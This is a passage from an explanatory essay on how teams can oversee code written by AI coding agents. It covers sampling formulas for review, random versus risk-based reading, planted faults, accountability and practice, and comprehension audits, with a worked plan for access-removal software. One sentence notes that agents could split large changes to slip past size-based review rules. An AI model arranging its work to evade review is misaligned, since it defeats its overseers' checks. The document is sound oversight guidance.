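The Department of Defense standard assumes that a supplier produces a series of lots in a "stable environment", each under essentially the same conditions. Coding agents come fairly close to this while the model and its instructions stay the same, and they produce enough work to sample. When the vendor replaces the model a few months later, the inspection record describes a different producer, so a team should treat the new model as a new supplier, with no credit for its predecessor's good lots.

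Software changes also vary far more than bolts do. A hundred good changes to page layouts are weak evidence that a change to permissions is good, so the team needs separate records for different kinds of work.

The size of a lot also matters. If a lot is a week's work, ten good lots take ten weeks, and a model that lasts three months would be on reduced inspection for only about three weeks. If a lot is a day's work, the agents could earn reduced inspection in two weeks, but on much less evidence. Suppose one change in ten is faulty, and an engineer reads five changes a day and accepts the day's work if she finds no fault. A reader who catches every fault would accept ten days in a row only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). A reader who catches 39% of faults, like the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, would accept all ten 14% of the time, and the team would then relax its checks on a very unreliable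 agent.

The method may be too coarse for critical software, because the American standard is meant for acceptable fault rates of 0.01% (one item in 10,000) or higher.

### How many changes to read

Suppose a fraction r of all changes is faulty. To have a probability d of finding at least one fault, someone has to read

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − r)

randomly chosen changes. This is the earlier formula for a clean record, solved for the number of checks. If the reader catches only a share c of the faults she reads, r becomes c × r. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault:

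| Faulty changes | Perfect reader | Reader who catches 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 76 |
| 5% | 59 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 767 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,680 |

The formula assumes a very large supply of changes, so a small team can read somewhat fewer. If nine of the 931 changes that Twill merged in November were faulty, a perfect reader would need to read about 260, and one who catches 39% of faults would need to read about 680. At ten minutes each, 680 changes would take 113 hours, most of one engineer's month. Reading a sample can therefore reveal fairly quickly that an agent has become bad, but it takes much more reading to find out that a good agent has become slightly worse.

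Improving a reader's ability to catch faults helps as much as having her read more. If she caught 78% of faults instead of 39%, she would need to read about half as many changes.

### Why some of the reading should be random

It makes sense to read the riskiest changes first, such as those that affect permissions or delete data. But a team's rules for picking out those changes can cover only the risks it has thought of. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) examines 22 incidents in a working system built on AI agents. A retrospective audit found that checks based on past failures would have blocked 87% of repeats but no new kinds of failure. People who looked at the system from a user's point of view had caught about 70% of the incidents.

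Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a month, ten of them faulty, and the risk rules select 100 changes that include eight of the faulty ones. An engineer who reads only those 100 will miss the other two. If she also reads 100 of the remaining 900 at random, she has a 21% chance of seeing at least one of the two. If the same thing happens every month, her chance of seeing at least one fault that the rules missed rises to about 94% over a year.

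A random sample also lets the reviewer estimate how often the changes that the rules don't select are faulty, which she can't learn from the risky changes. Agents and colleagues can't arrange their work to avoid a random sample, but they might split a large change in two if they know that the rules select changes of more than 500 lines.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies record what review each of a random sample of outputs received, which defects emerged, how serious they were and how long they took to find. These records are delayed because someone has to find the defects first. Companies can sample trajectories at random too, and reviewing that sample also provides the human labels needed to correct a judge model's score.

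### Planted faults

Airport screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three reasons: screeners see threats more often, they get feedback, and their employer can measure their performance. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

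In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. They had 102 students search 250 displays of L-like shapes for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the original 250 and false alarms stayed rare.

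When students had to look for both T and O, planting targets helped more with whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, and that they help only if they resemble the real ones. Searching for letters is much simpler than reviewing code, but programmers also caught more silent defects after learning how they had done on earlier tasks.

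Becker and colleagues also list remedies that had failed to make people better at finding rare targets, such as making them wait before answering or showing them where they hadn't looked. These failures are a reason to doubt rules that require reviewers to spend a minimum time on each change.

In a software team, a colleague could plant a fault in an unreleasable copy of a change and tell the reviewer afterwards. The results would also give the team its own estimate of c for the formula above. With 50 planted faults and a catch rate near 39%, the margin of error is about 14 points.

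That estimate holds only for the kinds of fault the colleague plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. People may also find omissions hard to notice, so someone planting faults in the access-removal software should sometimes delete a necessary step, such as the code that closes Maria's Slack sessions.

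### Accountability, practice and rotation

In some experiments, people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Reviewers should therefore be accountable for the faults they miss rather than for the number of changes they review.

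Accountability had a weaker effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Another possible safeguard, asking reviewers to form their own view first, didn't protect the physicians in the heart-sound experiment.

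Regular work without AI is meant to preserve skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why companies may neglect it. A better automatic checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker works, so a company that minimises its costs pays for less practice, even if nobody is careless. In the paper's example, a company with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% for a company with the weakest one. When the checker fails, staff at the first company detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the second. These figures come from the model's assumptions.

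Some regulators therefore require practice. According to Gan and Gan, American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they return. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of performance on a manual approach than total experience. This finding supports frequent practice over occasional courses, although pilots who fly more may differ in other ways. In software, an equivalent might be diagnosing one planted fault without AI every two weeks.

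Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents to help them stay attentive. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests rotating reviews among teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" and bringing in outside experts. Neither reports a trial of rotation. Rotation also has a drawback, since reviewers give deeper feedback on files they know. A team could keep one regular reader for each part of the code and rotate a second, who independently reads a few of the same changes.

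### Comprehension audits

Planted faults test whether people notice mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check that people also understand what they have accepted from their agents. They designed the audits for companies developing the most advanced AI, but think other software teams could adapt them.

An auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment or a new component, which may consist of hundreds of changes. The auditor picks some contributions because they show signs of risk, such as a lack of human review, and others at random. The people responsible get short notice before a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, which resembles the oral defence of a thesis. They have to explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display the work, but not to answer questions. For the access-removal software,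 an auditor might ask what happens if Okta reports Priya's new team before it reports that she has left the old one.

No single person has to know everything, but for each important aspect somebody must be able to answer. The auditor then gives one of three grades:

- Pass: the team understands the contribution well enough, perhaps with small gaps.
- Conditional pass: the team has a gap in a less critical area, or has lost an expert, and must fix this by a deadline.
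- Failure: the team doesn't understand something important. The company must pause every release that depends on the contribution until the team has closed the gap.

A unit that repeatedly fails audits can lose its authority to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for a failed audit.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate the number of audits with the formula above. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. This assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding, which nobody has tested.

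Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections to their audits. People might cram for the meeting, so the notice is short and auditors grade what the team understood when it accepted the work. Auditors may find it hard to tell that from what someone learned the night before. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may go easy on it, so Bodkin and colleagues prefer mandatory outside audits and don't want companies to choose their auditors. They hope the ban on punishment will prevent scapegoating, though coworkers may still blame the person whose answer stopped a release. They tell those who think AI review is enough that nobody has shown it to be adequate. A team can understand its design thoroughly and still overlook a silent defect, so these audits can't replace reading the code.

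Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. The proposed pilot would have two outside auditors conduct at least 22 audits over three months, taking about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's staff time. One aim is for auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues admit that finding few gaps could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect ignorance. The pilot could help to show which is true by including a few people who have deliberately not read the work they present, because the audits don't work if those people pass.

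### An allocation for the access-removal software

Suppose agents make 200 changes a week to the access-removal software, and one engineer has ten hours a week to read them. All 200 have to pass the scenarios, and the team could divide the reading like this:

| Treatment | Kind of change | Changes a week | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always read | Who loses which access, deletion of data, the specification, the scenarios | 20 | 6 h 40 min (20 minutes each) |
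| Sampled | Connections to Slack, Jira and Google Drive, retries, logs | 80, of which she reads 20 at random | 3 h 20 min (10 minutes each) |
| Only scored | Wording and layout of the administrator's screens | 100 | None |

David Heinemeier Hansson similarly left interface code unread. The team can safely do this only if its interface code cannot change anyone's access, so that a fault there can confuse an administrator but not delete a drive. An ordinary program should sort the changes by the files they touch and put any change that fits two groups into the stricter one. Each week, a colleague plants one fault among the changes the engineer reads, and someone checks in the real services whether ten people who recently left their jobs still have access.

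Suppose a new model starts writing silent defects into one in 20 of the sampled changes. If the engineer catches 39% of the defects she reads, she must read 153 changes for a 95% chance of catching at least one defect. At 20 a week, that takes nearly eight weeks, and by then the supplier may be about to replace the model again.

When a new model arrives, the team should therefore return to full reading of the sampled group. For two weeks, the engineer reads all 80 of the group's changes each week. The total of 160 is just enough for that 95% chance, and her reading time doubles to 20 hours a week. If only one change in 100 had a defect, she would have less than a 50% chance of finding one, so the team has to accept that risk or pay for more reading.

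Full reading should also resume when anyone finds a serious fault that passed every scenario, or when a former employee's account is still open after it should have been closed. If another serious fault turns up during the two weeks, the agents stop changing that part of the software until somebody has found and corrected the cause. Otherwise, the engineer goes back to reading 20 changes a week.

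The team should write these rules down in advance and have a program apply them. Otherwise, when a new model arrives just before a release, someone will probably argue that it hardly differs from the old one.
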